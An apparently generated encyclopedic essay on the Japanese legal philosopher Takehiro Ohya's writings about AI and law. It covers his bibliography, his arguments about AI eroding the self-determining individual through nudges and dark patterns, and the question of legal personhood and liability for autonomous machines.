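# Takehiro Ohya's writings in Japanese collective books and journal issues on robots, AI and law

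## Which books and journal issues on AI and law did Ohya write for?

Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕, also romanised Oya or Ooya) is a Japanese legal philosopher and a professor in the Faculty of Law at Keio University in Tokyo. He studies the nature of legal interpretation and how information technology affects law and politics. Since 2017 he has written about artificial intelligence in several Japanese law books and journals, usually alongside scholars from other fields of law. His best-known piece on the subject is the third chapter of ロボット・AIと法 (*The Laws of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, 2018), which is about robots, AI and the individual who makes their own decisions.

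Ohya received his law degree from the University of Tokyo in 1997, moved to Nagoya University in 2001 and came to Keio in October 2015, according to his staff profile, Keio University's *Ohya, Takehiro*. His interest in technology long predates the present AI boom. In a 2019 interview, Keio University's *Jurisprudence*, he recalled that his supervisor, the legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue, thought his work on the philosophy of language too abstract and advised him to find a more specific topic that would help him get a job. He chose the social effects of the internet, which hardly anyone was studying in the 1990s. He published books on freedom and surveillance in 2007 and 2014. In this work he draws on two American constitutional scholars, Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein, and especially on Lessig's point that whoever designs our surroundings also limits what we can do in them. With AI, he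 took up a new version of an old question about what happens to legal systems that presuppose that each human being is an autonomous person.

### Collective books and special issues

For a Japanese multi-author law book, the editors recruit specialists who each cover the subject from their own field, and a commercial publisher sells the book to academics, practising lawyers, officials and students. Such books on AI came out one after another between 2016 and 2018, as Yokota (横田, 2019) noted in *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*, a review of *AIと憲法* (*AI and the Constitution*), edited by the constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto. Yokota described that volume as a specialist book disguised as a general one.

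A special issue (特集) serves the same purpose within a journal. The editors of a periodical such as the monthly 法律時報 (*Hōritsu Jihō*) or the quarterly 論究ジュリスト (*Ronkyū Jurist*) set aside pages for one theme, somebody writes a short statement of purpose, and several scholars contribute articles of a few pages each. Suizu (水津, 2022) opened a 法律時報 issue on AI and civil law with such a statement, *企画趣旨*. Suizu wrote that earlier computer systems carried out decisions people had made, whereas current AI is said to judge and decide for itself, and that this matters for civil law because lawyers have built it around persons and their acts. The articles accordingly covered persons, contracts and torts (wrongs for which the victim can claim compensation).

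### The works from 2017 to 2024

The fullest public list of Ohya's work is *OHYA Takehiro 大屋 雄裕*, his entry in the National Institute of Informatics (NII) database of state-funded research. It has 178 items, including some duplicates. Of these, four books and four journal articles concern AI and law or a closely related subject.

| Date | Title | Editors and publisher | Ohya's part |
|---|---|---|---|
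| 2017 | 論究ジュリスト (*Ronkyū Jurist*), no. 22 | Journal, Yuhikaku | Article, pp. 48–54: 外なる他者・内なる他者―動物とAIの権利 ("The Other Outside, the Other Inside: Rights of Animals and AI") |
| November 2017 | AIがつなげる社会 (*The Society That AI Connects*) | Masaki Fukuda, Shūya Hayashi, Satoshi Narihara; Kobundo | Contributor |
| April 2018 | ロボット・AIと法 (*The Laws of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*) | Masao Yanaga, Jōji (George) Shishido; Yuhikaku | Chapter 3, pp. 59–78: ロボット・AIと自己決定する個人 ("Robots, AI and the Self-Determining Individual") |
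| June 2019 | 法律時報 (*Hōritsu Jihō*), no. 1109 | Journal, Nippon Hyoronsha | Article, pp. 58–63: 技術の統制、統制の技術 ("Control of Technology, Technology of Control") |
| 2019 | 法律時報, vol. 91, no. 12 | Journal, Nippon Hyoronsha | Article, pp. 108–114: 価値と分配と効率性 ("Value, Distribution and Efficiency"), on consumer law |
| February 2020 | 人工知能と人間・社会 (*Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society*) | Shin'ichirō Inaba, Ohya, Minao Kukita, Narihara, Fukuda, Tomoaki Watanabe; Keiso Shobo | Co-editor |
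| August 2020 | AIと社会と法 (*AI, Society and Law*) | Shishido, Ohya, Sōichirō Kozuka, Ichirō Satō; Yuhikaku | Co-editor and co-author |
| 2024 | 法律時報, vol. 96, no. 10 | Journal, Nippon Hyoronsha | Article, pp. 55–59: 意思・契約・個人 ("Will, Contract, Individual"), on the future of consumer law |

Two cells in the last column give little detail. For the Kobundo book, *AIがつなげる社会* (Fukuda, Hayashi and Narihara [福田, 林 and 成原], 2017), the National Diet Library's catalogue lists only the titles of the opening pieces, and Ohya's comes well after them. NII confirms that he contributed, together with Shishido and Yamamoto, but gives no chapter title either.

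The Keiso book *人工知能と人間・社会*, by Inaba, Ohya and colleagues (稲葉, 大屋 and colleagues, 2020), has nine chapters. Kyushu University's notice for the book lists all nine titles without author names. The library record gives names for the first three chapters, and Ohya's is not among them. Any chapter he wrote would be among the other six, which include "AI and Government" (AIと統治) and "Profiling, Reasons, Personality" (プロファイリング・理由・人格). Either topic would suit him, but that doesn't prove he wrote the chapter.

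The other 2020 volume, *AI to Shakai to Ho* (Shishido, Ooya and colleagues, 2020), collects round-table discussions that ran in 論究ジュリスト for two years from spring 2018. Its ten chapters start with the data trade and smart contracts, move through medical support, copyright and the replacement of labour, and end with a discussion of whether law is undergoing a paradigm shift. The union catalogue of Japanese academic libraries lists the book at 232 libraries, a respectable number for a specialist title.

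The journal articles all appeared in 法律時報, but they vary in how closely they relate to AI. Suizu mentions two special issues the journal ran in 2019, one on criminal regulation of AI and one on AI and intellectual property, but Ohya's two articles from that year appeared in other issues. He wrote the June article under a research grant on justice, liberty and AI. The other came from a consumer-law project, and its title does not mention AI. The 2024 article is also about consumer law, but it appeared in a feature on law and governance in a society that uses digital technology and AI.

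Nothing on the list is later than 2025. For that year, NII lists articles on free elections and on criminal trials, and a conference paper with Taiki Tōdō on managing workers by algorithm, but no new collective book on AI and law. Ohya belongs to a 2026–2029 project on workplace safety whose keywords include labour management by AI, so more work on that subject may follow.

### The plan of the 2018 book

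ロボット・AIと法 has thirteen contributors, twelve numbered chapters and one short extra piece. Ten of the contributors were professors or associate professors when it came out. The others were Fumiko Kudō, a researcher at a private firm; Kensaku Fukui, a practising lawyer; and Yoshiharu Ichikawa, a part-time lecturer at Keio. Yanaga (弥永, 2018) explained in the preface, *はしがき*, that the book was written because lawmakers had not expected robots and AI to spread as they have when they wrote the existing rules, and keeping those rules unchanged could have bad results for people and society.

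Two overviews come first, Shishido's on Japanese policy and Kudō's on Europe and the United States. The two theoretical chapters follow, Ohya's on the self-determining individual and Yamamoto's on whether robots and AI will take away human dignity. In a short guide to the chapters, Shishido explained that legal philosophy and constitutional law are the fields in which lawyers ask what a human being, a society and law are, so Ohya and Yamamoto were given the case in which AI changes the answers. Shishido advised readers to compare the two chapters, since Ohya questions a social order with the individual as its unit, while Yamamoto asks how to keep the familiar picture of the individual. Ohya had about twenty pages, one of the smallest shares of the book.

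From Chapter 5 on, the arrangement is by field of law:

- administrative regulation (Akemi Yokota)
- contracts (Makiko Kimura), with Ichikawa's five pages on cartels after it
- civil liability for self-driving cars (Gen Gotō)
- robot surgery (Yanaga)
- criminal liability (Shin'ya Fukamachi)
- AI in criminal justice (Hiroki Sasakura)
- intellectual property (Fukui)
- robot weapons in international law (Seigo Iwamoto)

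In *Robot / AI to Ho* (Yanaga and Shishido 2018), the editors took no side on whether robots and AI need a separate field of "robot law". They wanted to describe concrete problems first. Shishido, introducing the book in English on a University of Tokyo page, repeated the first chapter's claim that it serves both as an introduction to law and as a reintroduction for people with legal training, and admitted that this was something of a sales pitch.

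Fumio Shimpo, a Keio colleague of Ohya's who also writes on the law of robots, is not among the thirteen. It is less clear whether both wrote for some other volume. Shimpo is not named in any of the book entries in NII's list, but several entries list only two or three names and then "and others", and the Kobundo book alone had about twenty contributors. The recent articles in *Papers*, Keio University's list of Shimpo's work, are by Shimpo alone or with co-authors other than Ohya.

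### What anyone can read, and what is only in print

NII marks none of the eight works as open access. The National Diet Library holds paper copies of the Kobundo volume and the 2018 book, *ロボット・AIと法* (Yanaga and Shishido [弥永 and 宍戸], 2018). Yuhikaku has put a sample of the 2018 book online, containing Yanaga's preface, the full contents list and Shishido's guide to the chapters. Someone without the printed book can therefore read only the section headings of Ohya's chapter and Shishido's two-sentence summary of it.

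Ohya's openly available texts on the same questions partly make up for this. The earliest, *自律と責任における顕教と密教* (大屋, 2016), is a compressed outline in note form, dated 2 February 2016, on the website of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Its title borrows a Buddhist distinction between public and secret teaching. *自律・代理・信頼* (Ohya, 2018) is the transcript of a talk to a lay audience. Ohya's later article *AGI と社会と人類と*, published in the ministry's journal, deals with artificial general intelligence, legal personality and education. These texts are good evidence of what he thinks, but weaker evidence of what he wrote in any particular printed chapter.

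### Four legal ideas

Ohya's arguments assume some legal vocabulary. A **legal person** is anyone or anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. In Japan that means human beings and organisations such as companies and foundations. Okamoto (岡本, 2020), in *AI への法人格付与に関する私法上の覚書⑴*, asked whether AI could be one too. The requirements are not demanding. Under Article 3 of the Civil Code every human being qualifies from birth, with no test of intelligence, so a baby can own a house while a representative acts for it. Companies qualify without having bodies, and foundations without having members either.

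Okamoto, following the civil lawyer Eiichi Hoshino, explains that treating a company as a person keeps its property separate from its members' debts. Incorporation reserves that property for the company's own creditors, and the members' private creditors cannot touch it. If a member goes bankrupt, for example, the company keeps its vans. Theorists used to argue over whether such a body is a real social entity or a fiction of the law, and Ohya takes the fiction view in his 2016 outline.

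Legal personhood can also be limited, because under Article 34 a company's capacity extends only as far as its purposes. Animals are not legal persons. In 1996 the Mito District Court considered a suit in which lawyers had named a flock of wintering bean geese as the plaintiff, and it found no statutory basis for letting a natural object sue. Okamoto concludes that Japanese law could make an AI a legal person, but that this would be premature while an AI has no interests of its own to protect. The same article cites Ohya's 2017 piece on animals and AI in a footnote to a passage about thought experiments that rest on seemingly excessive hopes for the technology. Okamoto was writing in 2020 and could cite several AI researchers who doubted that general AI was near.

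**Negligence** is the usual basis for liability. It makes people pay for harm that they foresaw or should have foreseen. Ohya notes in his outline that this standard has become objective, meaning that it depends on what a person could have known and should have expected, whatever they actually thought. A driver who never noticed a warning sign is therefore still at fault for ignoring it. **Strict liability** does not require fault. Ohya's example is Japan's nuclear damage statute, under which a plant's operator has to pay for an accident however carefully it ran the plant.

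**Self-determination** means making one's own choices, which the law treats as a ground for holding people to the results. A tenant, for example, owes rent because the tenant chose to sign the lease. Modern civil codes were written for a rational, strong-willed *homo economicus* who knows their own interests and can bear this responsibility. Legal scholars have long doubted this figure. Okamoto cites Eiichi Makino, who called it a fiction in 1935, and Hoshino, who thought real people were emotional, careless and easily led. Ohya raises a newer concern in his current research project, which he describes in KAKEN's *Development of AI Technology and Transformation of Person* (2024). He writes that people can no longer make substantive decisions without help from AI, and that somebody else may be steering that help. If so, it is unclear why the person who decided should answer for the results,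 and he thinks a model that bases responsibility on self-determination cannot resolve this.

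## What does his 2018 chapter say AI does to the self-determining individual?

According to Shishido's summary in 宍戸, 工藤 and colleagues (2018), Ohya thinks AI calls into question a society whose basic unit is the individual. Law has so far assumed that people answer for what they do because they willed it. Shishido called this link between will, act and responsibility a fiction and wrote that Ohya asks provocative questions about what kind of society and law could come next.

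The published headings give the order of the chapter.

| Part | Headings within it | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of the legal system | The indivisible individual; law as protection and exclusion | 60 |
| Questions about the autonomy of self-determination | The challenge of cognitive science; the power of architecture; care for happiness; new possibilities | 63 |
| Manipulation and control that people do not notice | Awareness of regulation; no way out | 69 |
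| Questions about the personhood of the one who acts | The world of persons and things; the human condition | 71 |
| The prospect of a society without persons | (none) | 74 |
| Column: problems concerning cyborgs | (none) | 76 |

*自律・代理・信頼* is the fullest of Ohya's openly available texts on these subjects. He gave it as a talk in December 2018, eight months after the book came out.

### The individual as the unit of law

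A year before the chapter, Ohya used almost the same phrase as "indivisible individual" in *法哲学と法哲学の対話* (2017), a book of debates between him and the legal philosopher Kaoru Andō. Andō had headed one passage "the individual is a group". The headings of Ohya's reply start with the individual as an indivisible being and end with personhood as a fiction.

In his 2018 talk, Ohya explains why law needs individuals. When somebody causes harm, the victim bears the loss unless the law shifts it, for example by awarding damages. People who expect to pay damages will try not to cause harm, so a rule about what happens afterwards also affects what people do beforehand, a point Ohya takes from Lessig. The rule only has this effect if people can predict the results of their actions and change course. Ohya thinks this is why lawyers divide the world into persons, who can do this, and things, which can't.

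Another passage in the talk fits the heading on protection and exclusion. He says the rational person assumed by the civil codes was a mature man with enough property to pay for his mistakes. The law put women and children under the protection and supervision of the head of the household, which also confined them to the home.

As an example (not Ohya's), suppose Aya needs a kettle and buys one from an online shop. On the classical view, she owes the price because she wanted the kettle and clicked "buy". Now suppose the shop's software gets better and better at predicting and influencing what she clicks on.

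### Doubts about autonomous choice

The chapter's second part is its longest, at about six pages. The closest material on cognitive science in the talk is Sunstein's point that people rely on mental shortcuts. For example, they assume that a trend will continue, or accept the default because choosing takes effort. If the shop has already ticked the box for a three-year warranty, Aya may well leave it ticked.

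In the 2017 debate, Ohya also recalled an older attack on the link between will and responsibility, which does not depend on AI. It came from a dispute between two schools of criminal law. One held that offenders deserve punishment because they freely chose to offend. The other replied that poverty and lack of education strongly influence what people do, and that punishment should therefore educate. Andō proposed setting free will aside and basing punishment on how dangerous a person is. Ohya observed that the state could then intervene before any crime had happened, and that the public already demands this of the police in cases of stalking and child abuse.

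Lessig uses "architecture" to mean the built surroundings of social life, and lists it with law, social norms and markets as a way of controlling behaviour. Ohya's example is a city that doesn't want homeless people to sleep in an underpass. It could punish them, persuade them to leave or subsidise cheap lodgings. It could also fill the space with objects, as Tokyo's government did near Shinjuku station, calling them art. Ohya once checked all the sofas in the international departure lobby at Nagoya's airport and found that none had three seats in a row without an armrest between them. He couldn't lie down there, though he could at Incheon in South Korea. The layout of the web page controls Aya's behaviour in the same way.

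"Care for happiness" relates to what Ohya calls, in the talk, the marriage of freedom and happiness. John Stuart Mill thought that people know best what makes them happy, so leaving them free should also make them as happy as possible. If people often misjudge their own interests, this no longer follows, and others may offer to look after their happiness. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed nudges, such as serving salad with a burger unless the customer asks for chips.

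Ohya's example is Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories. When a swindler is about to make off with a pearl necklace, Jeeves quietly takes the case out of a coat pocket without warning his employer, Bertie Wooster. Bertie comes to like having his life run this way, and Ohya asks how different we are when we follow Amazon's recommendations.

The heading "new possibilities" doesn't identify them, but in the talk the hopeful one is an electronic Jeeves that works for its user. If a user has decided to boycott a company but can't remember which products it makes, an AI could alert them when they pick one up in a shop, and they could still buy it. Ohya compares this to writing notes. We have long stored memories outside our heads, and we still regard decisions based on them as our own.

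### Control that people do not notice

The state has to publish its laws so that people know what it forbids and can choose whether to obey, whereas an armrest works whether or not anyone knows why it is there. Ohya makes the point about publishing laws in a later article, *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* (大屋, 2021), where he writes that publication is supposed to let citizens change their behaviour themselves.

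In the talk, Ohya came closest to "no way out" when he discussed whether people can remove whoever is steering them. Voters can replace politicians who misjudge what they want, but users can't vote out the big technology companies, which answer to their shareholders. His most extreme example was China's planned social credit system, which would link people's records to the state's identity system. Nobody could leave it, and nobody would supervise its supervisors. He borrowed the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's term "digital Leninism" for this danger, but said he was not judging what the Chinese government was doing at the time.

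Suppose the shop puts the cheapest kettle on the ninth page of Aya's results. She can still find it if she is patient. But if the shop removes it from her results, she has no reason to look for it. Trying another shop won't help if all the shops use the same software.

### Persons, things and a society without persons

In the talk, Ohya describes a "world of persons and things" in which persons can form a will, act on it, and bind each other by agreement. Persons control things, though some things, like volcanoes, are controlled by nobody. But he argues that the legal individual was never the same as a single human being. In the typical post-war Japanese household the husband earned the money, the wife managed it, and the outside world dealt with them as one unit. He sees no problem in treating a human and their AI as one unit too, in which the human would manage decisions more than make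 them.

This resembles a cyborg, but Ohya doesn't mention cyborgs in the talk, and the title of the chapter's column doesn't indicate his argument.

Ohya had about two pages for the society without persons. His 2021 article, whose title includes the very similar phrase "governance without personhood" (人格なき統治), is about Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future society that merges digital systems with the physical world. Ohya starts with air conditioners. People used to set the temperature, but newer machines measure how warm the people in the room are, track their movements and adjust themselves. They still need people, but only as something to observe. In such a system, deliberate human action mostly gets in the way. For example, shop assistants used to record each customer's apparent age and sex by pressing a key on the till, and for some twenty years they nearly always entered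 Ohya as a man in his forties.

In this society, when a sensor found a fault in Aya's old kettle, a new one would arrive without Aya having decided to buy it.

### When does the purchase stop being Aya's own?

Ohya suggests in the talk that a person's decision can still be their own when an AI bases its advice on tendencies they aren't aware of, as long as they have a real opportunity to check and adjust what the AI does.

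By this test, Aya's purchase is still her own if the shop ranks the kettles for her, or if it ticks the warranty box and she can see and remove the tick. It is no longer her own if the shop hides the cheap kettle. Automatic delivery could pass if Aya set it up herself and can cancel it, though it seems more drastic. It would then be more her own choice than a kettle she picked by hand from a doctored list.

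The difficulty is deciding what counts as a real opportunity. Ohya later gave a good example to a government panel on consumer law (消費者委員会, *消費者法制度のパラダイムシフトに関する専門調査会（第3回）議事録*, 2024). A website offers either ten large apples for 3,980 yen or ten kilograms of apples at a higher price. It hides nothing, but hardly anyone can tell which is the better deal because people don't know what a large apple weighs. This is a "dark pattern", a design that leads users to act against their own interests without realising it. So the test should probably be whether ordinary people could actually use the opportunity.

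It also matters whose interests the software serves. Jeeves has good reason to keep Bertie happy, since Bertie can dismiss him. The shop's software acts for both Aya and the shop, which Ohya compares to an agent representing both sides of a deal.

### Does steering show that self-determination is false?

Ohya's 2018 chapter shows only that self-determination comes in degrees. A default changes how many people eat salad, but those who really want chips still get them. The law already recognises degrees by giving special protection to minors and to adults under guardianship. Ohya's own remedies also assume that people keep some control, since a warning is useless to somebody who can't change their mind.

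Ohya makes a better argument in his 2024 talk to the panel. The existing rules protect particular groups of people who are less able to decide for themselves, whereas a dark pattern can lead almost anyone to make a mistake. A dark pattern also doesn't require bad intentions. A shop may show two page designs to random visitors, keep the one that sells more, and repeat this until it has a misleading page that nobody set out to make. A court therefore can't tell whether a purchase was self-determined just by asking who the buyer was or what the seller intended. This is a serious problem for the old model, even if people are still capable of choosing.

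The apple page doesn't need to predict anything about the individual buyer, so how well the software predicts matters less than it may seem. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa complained that personal recommendations worked badly. The day after a trip to Okinawa, he would get advertisements for trips to Okinawa. That was in early 2024, and such systems may well have improved since.

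Ohya also needs to explain why AI should end the fiction of the self-determining individual, which has been useful for so long. Lawyers have kept it even though they have known for generations that real people are not fully rational. Showing again that it is false won't change their minds, so he needs to show that it has stopped being useful.

His texts suggest two reasons. In the 2018 talk he says that liability only guides people who can understand the rules and avoid breaking them, and that this is getting harder as society becomes more complex. The 2021 article adds that there is now an alternative. If machines can prevent harm directly, the law depends less on people foreseeing it.

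These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but I don't think they show that the fiction is finished.

Ohya does not measure how much foresight people have lost, and society was becoming more complex long before AI. Companies cope with complexity by hiring staff and advisers, and the law still treats them as persons. Ohya similarly proposes to keep the fiction of the self-determining individual but count a human being and their AI as one individual.

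### What changed in the 2021 and 2024 articles

In the 2021 article, Ohya imagines a vending machine that has data showing he is being treated for high blood pressure. It doesn't show him the salty soups, so he can't buy one even if he wants to. This might lengthen his life and so give him more freedom overall, and he asks what is wrong with it. His former supervisor Inoue objects to such paternalism, arguing that nobody is wise enough to run other people's lives. Ohya thinks this objection is weak against a system with far better information than any human.

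Ohya himself is concerned about what people could no longer do. In one example, a poor mother buys one bowl of noodles, gives it to her child and says that she isn't hungry. A smart speaker then announces that she needs to eat. In the Greek myth, a king orders a servant to kill the infant Paris, but the servant leaves him on a mountain, where a shepherd finds him. Automatic enforcement would prevent this kind of disobedience, though Ohya admits that sparing Paris led to the Trojan War. He also worries that a system for punishing jaywalkers would punish someone who went back to help an old person who had fallen.

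Human officials can make exceptions in such cases. If no human is involved in carrying out the rules, the designers have to build in human values from the start. Ohya suspects this is why policy documents on AI so often emphasise being "human-centred". In the 2018 talk, he treated human weakness mainly as a problem AI could help with. By 2021 he also saw some value in it, because people, though imperfect, can correct flaws in the rules.

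A footnote in the article also confirms that Ohya wrote "Profiling, Reasons, Personality" in the 2020 Keiso book. It is 37 pages long, nearly twice the length of the 2018 chapter.

NII lists the 2024 article, "Will, Contract, Individual", among the results of Ohya's current project on AI and the person. The closest openly available text is his talk to the consumer-law panel that February. He asks there whether the "strong individual" of modern law, who knows what they want and acts on it, ever existed. If we were all like that, he says, there would be no obesity and no hangovers. He gives more weight to weakness of will here than in his 2018 talk, which stressed complexity and mental shortcuts.

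He also criticises Sunstein's defence of nudges, which is that people can choose whether to accept them. Ohya replies that somebody who chooses badly may choose badly here too, and that a nudge can also influence this choice. The economist Murooka, another panel member, answered that one can present two options neutrally and ask people to pick one. Ohya accepted that this can work in practice but still thought the theoretical problem was unsolved.

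His practical advice was modest. People disagree about what makes a life good but agree more about what makes it bad, so protecting them from harm is easier to justify. He likes a browser feature that shows a product's past prices, which exposes sellers who double the price just before a half-price sale. Some buyers will ignore every warning, and he said stopping them would need careful debate. The government is still discussing the subject, and the 消費者委員会's *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第3回）議事録* (2026) lists a presentation on how AI is changing the way consumers make decisions.

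Ohya has kept the idea of treating a person and their AI as one. It is one of two models he plans to develop by March 2028, according to KAKEN's outline of the project. In the other, which he didn't propose in the 2018 talk, people organise in groups to resist manipulation.

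## Who should answer for harm caused by a machine that acts on its own?

Ohya gave his fullest open answer to this question in the 2016 outline he wrote for a study group at the communications ministry. Readers have to fill in some of the steps.

### The responsibility gap

A machine that keeps learning may change in ways nobody could have predicted, in which case its designer has not been negligent. The law could make the user responsible instead, for example by holding a driver responsible while the car drives itself, but Ohya asks what the AI would be for in that case. The result is a responsibility gap, meaning harm that is not the fault of the designer, the user or the victim. Ohya returned to the problem in a 2017 talk, listed by NII, on how to avoid a "liability gap".

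One proposal is to recognise the machine itself as a person and hold it responsible. Ohya notes that this raises odd questions, such as whether the machine would have a right to life. He mentions Masamune Shirow's manga *Ghost in the Shell*, in which an AI with unlimited time applies for political asylum. He also asks whether punishment means anything to something that can't suffer or fear death.

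### Ohya's reply

Ohya answers that the law has already stopped relying on most of the things a machine lacks.

Ohya points out that companies have no souls but can still act and owe money under the law. In his view, lawmakers grant legal personality to both human beings and companies for reasons of policy, so they could grant it to a "machine intelligence" too. Because the standard for negligence is now objective, he concludes that negligence is a condition courts apply after the event to decide who bears a loss, and that they can apply it to something with no inner life. Strict liability does not require even negligence, so he suggests that holding an AI responsible could be just another rule for sharing losses.

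Ohya thinks criminal law has moved in a similar direction, from retribution towards preventing further harm. Lawyers used to explain the punishment of companies as strict liability for other people's acts, but later accepted that a company can commit a crime itself. Some libertarians would abolish punishment and keep only damages. Ohya tentatively suggests a law based mainly on fines for harm caused by AI.

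This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine can't be a legal person because it has no mind, but it gives little reason to make a machine a legal person. If rules for sharing losses don't require the machine to have a mind, they don't require it to be a legal person either. For example, lawmakers made the operators of nuclear plants strictly liable without making the reactors legal persons.

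### The dispute with Andō over whether companies exist

Ohya's view of machines depends on his view of companies, which he defended in 2015 against Andō. The exchange, titled "Groups, and Only Groups", appeared in the journal 法学教室 and then in their 2017 book. For this exchange, Yuhikaku's sample of the book includes only the headings. In his, Andō states that groups exist and can't be reduced to their members, and then that only groups exist.

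According to the 2016 outline, Andō and Ohya agree that human beings and companies do not differ in their basic nature. Andō thinks a human being is one kind of corporate body, and is real in the same way as a company. Ohya thinks both are persons only because the law treats them as persons. Either could therefore accept a machine as a legal person, but Andō would presumably ask whether the machine was a real unit of the right kind, while Ohya would ask only whether the arrangement was useful.

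Most civil lawyers have lost interest in this question. In his 2024 article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Ohya quotes a textbook by Takashi Uchida, who wrote that the dispute no longer helps solve practical problems. He also quotes Suizu's comment on his debate with Andō. Suizu said that without some social reality the law would have nothing to deal with, and that the law obviously confers personality, so the two theories describe different sides of the same thing.

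Ohya's best example is an estate without a known heir. When somebody dies in Japan and it is unclear whether there are any heirs, Article 951 of the Civil Code automatically turns the estate into a legal person. This legal person has no members and does nothing, so it is hard to see what group Andō could find in it. It consists of, say, a house, some furniture and a bank account, which an administrator looks after. Without this rule the furniture would belong to nobody, and whoever took it first could keep it. If an heir turns up, the law treats the legal person as never having existed.

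Ohya uses the estate to illustrate what he calls instrumental personhood, which lawmakers grant because it is convenient. He contrasts this with essential personhood, which we owe to a being because of what it is, even if the consequences are awkward. Animal rights arguments usually have this form: if a dog can feel pain as we do, we have to respect that whatever it costs us. (The English abstract, *AGI, Society, and Human Being* (Ohya, 2024), calls this argument "ontological", but the Japanese word means deontological, or based on duty.)

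In May 2016 a draft report for a committee of the European Parliament proposed making some robots "electronic persons". Ohya classes this as instrumental personhood, because it was meant to make taxation easier and to settle claims for damage. He says lawmakers could do the same for today's AI if it were useful, and that essential personhood becomes the main question only with AGI.

### A car that learned the wrong thing

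In *AI and Law*, a short note published on Keio University's website, Ohya asks who should pay when a fully autonomous car causes an accident because it learned from incorrect data.

To compare the possible rules, suppose that a car has learned over several months that nobody ever steps off a certain kerb, so it no longer slows down there. One day a pedestrian does step off, and the car breaks her leg. Her medical bills and lost wages come to 3 million yen. The owner was reading in the back seat. (The details are not Ohya's, and the example leaves out Japan's special statute on car accidents.)

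| Rule | Who pays the 3 million yen? | What does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's negligence | The maker, if it should have foreseen the danger; otherwise the pedestrian bears the loss | How broadly the court describes the danger |
| User liability | The owner | Whether the owner has the money or insurance |
| Strict liability | Whoever the statute names, for example the maker | Whether the maker has the money or insurance |
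| Machine personhood | The car, out of its own funds | How much money somebody has put into the car |

Under the negligence rule, the maker will argue, correctly, that it could not have predicted this particular lesson. But it could probably have predicted that some cars would learn something dangerous if they kept learning without checks, and a court that takes this broader view will find it negligent. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than it first looks, although it doesn't vanish, because a maker may have run every sensible test.

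User liability compensates the pedestrian, but the owner must then watch the road or pay for harm he couldn't prevent. Under strict liability, the maker can insure itself and add the cost to the price, so all buyers share the loss. In his 2018 talk at the research institute RIKEN, Ohya listed insurance among the ways a society redistributes losses. The payer can still run out of money, however. In his debate with Andō, Ohya cited the Fukushima nuclear accident as a case where one may doubt whether the responsible party can pay for everything.

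This problem is acute for machine personhood, because a car doesn't earn a salary. If the law requires each car to hold 2 million yen, the pedestrian gets 1 million yen less than she is owed. If the law requires enough insurance, she gets the full amount, but she would also get it under strict liability with the same insurance.

In the AGI article, Ohya also asks what counts as an individual when machines are networked. If a central server sends each car its route and optimises the traffic as a whole, the individual could be the car, or the whole system with the car as one of its terminals. Human beings are separate individuals because nobody can feel another person's pain or look directly into their mind, but networked machines may have no such barriers. Ohya's example is the right to vote. If the system gets one vote, it has hardly any influence, but if every terminal gets one, they could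 all vote the same way and overwhelm the humans. The question also matters for liability, because the pedestrian would need to know whether she is suing one car or the entire fleet.

A footnote in the article traces this question to Ohya's chapter 人格と責任―ヒトならざる人の問うもの ("Personality and Responsibility: What Non-Human Persons Ask"), on pages 344 to 361 of the 2017 Kobundo book.

In the second case in Ohya's note for Keio, an AI misses a cancer on an X-ray and the doctor, who has the last look, fails to notice the mistake. But in *法哲学の視点でAIを考える*, a 2024 interview with Keio's Cyber Civilization Research Center, Ohya recommends letting AI remove the clearly normal images so that doctors can concentrate on the rest. A doctor who works this way never sees an X-ray that the AI wrongly removed. The question then is whether the hospital was careless in trusting the filter, which is much closer to the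 case of the car.

### Would machine personhood protect the makers?

A critic can object that machine personhood would mainly help manufacturers. People already set up companies to limit what they can lose. If each car were a legal person, a maker could give it very little money, sell it, and tell a pedestrian it injured to sue the car.

Ohya doesn't answer this objection directly in his open texts, but some of his points bear on it. If personhood is a matter of policy, lawmakers can reject a version that leaves victims uncompensated as bad policy. He also doesn't think the machine takes over its maker's moral responsibility. Ohya (2023), in *AI, Evil, and Ethics*, imagines a self-driving car that hits three pedestrians to protect its passenger. We would blame a human driver who did this. He writes that the AI can't be evil because it has no mind of its own, at least at present, and that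 any ethical criticism should go to the manufacturer that designed it.

That is an ethical point, and the maker's lawyer could accept it without conceding that the maker owes anything. Lawmakers could protect the pedestrian by making the car liable in addition to the maker, but then the car's personhood would be little more than a label for an insurance fund. So the case for making cars legal persons seems weak, even if Ohya is right that nothing in the nature of law rules it out.

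### Who will apologise?

In the 2016 outline, Ohya worries less about compensation than about what happens when the public notices how lawyers really assign responsibility. Under the public doctrine (顕教), people answer for their choices because they are autonomous. Under the insiders' doctrine (密教), responsibility is a set of rules for sharing losses that require neither autonomy nor a mind.

So far, human bodies have helped to hide the difference. A person has visible boundaries and can bow in apology or, in an earlier age, cut open their belly. A company can do neither, but it has always acted through particular people, which Ohya compares to a spirit possessing them. When a company does harm, the public can still look for somebody to apologise. Ohya thinks people often refuse to accept that only the organisation is responsible, as when citizens claim damages directly from individual public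 officials. When a driverless car does harm, there may be nobody the public can look to for an apology.

Ohya argues that a legal system depends on general acceptance by the people who live under it. He quotes the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha, who writes that citizens won't respect the law if it seems obscure or foreign to them, or if they think judges burden one group to please another. People also accept some results whose fairness they couldn't judge in advance, because they see themselves as self-governing. Ohya fears that if the public comes to see responsibility as a mere technique, people may lose confidence in the law, and he wonders about a new Luddite movement.

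The philosopher Makoto Kureha offers some support for the point about apologies in *ロボットは謝るべきか?* (呉羽, 2022). He recalls that Microsoft apologised when its chatbot Tay produced hate speech in 2016, and he quotes a manga character who, furious at an apology from a program, demands to see a human being. But he also cites experiments in which a robot's apology helped to restore trust. One of his examples is the robot Erica, which apologises for not having heard a question properly, a much less serious matter than a broken leg.

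The Tay case also suggests a solution. The head of the car company can bow in apology for an accident caused by a self-driving car, just as he can for one caused by faulty brakes. This only works while the company accepts responsibility for the accident, which is another reason not to let it blame the car.

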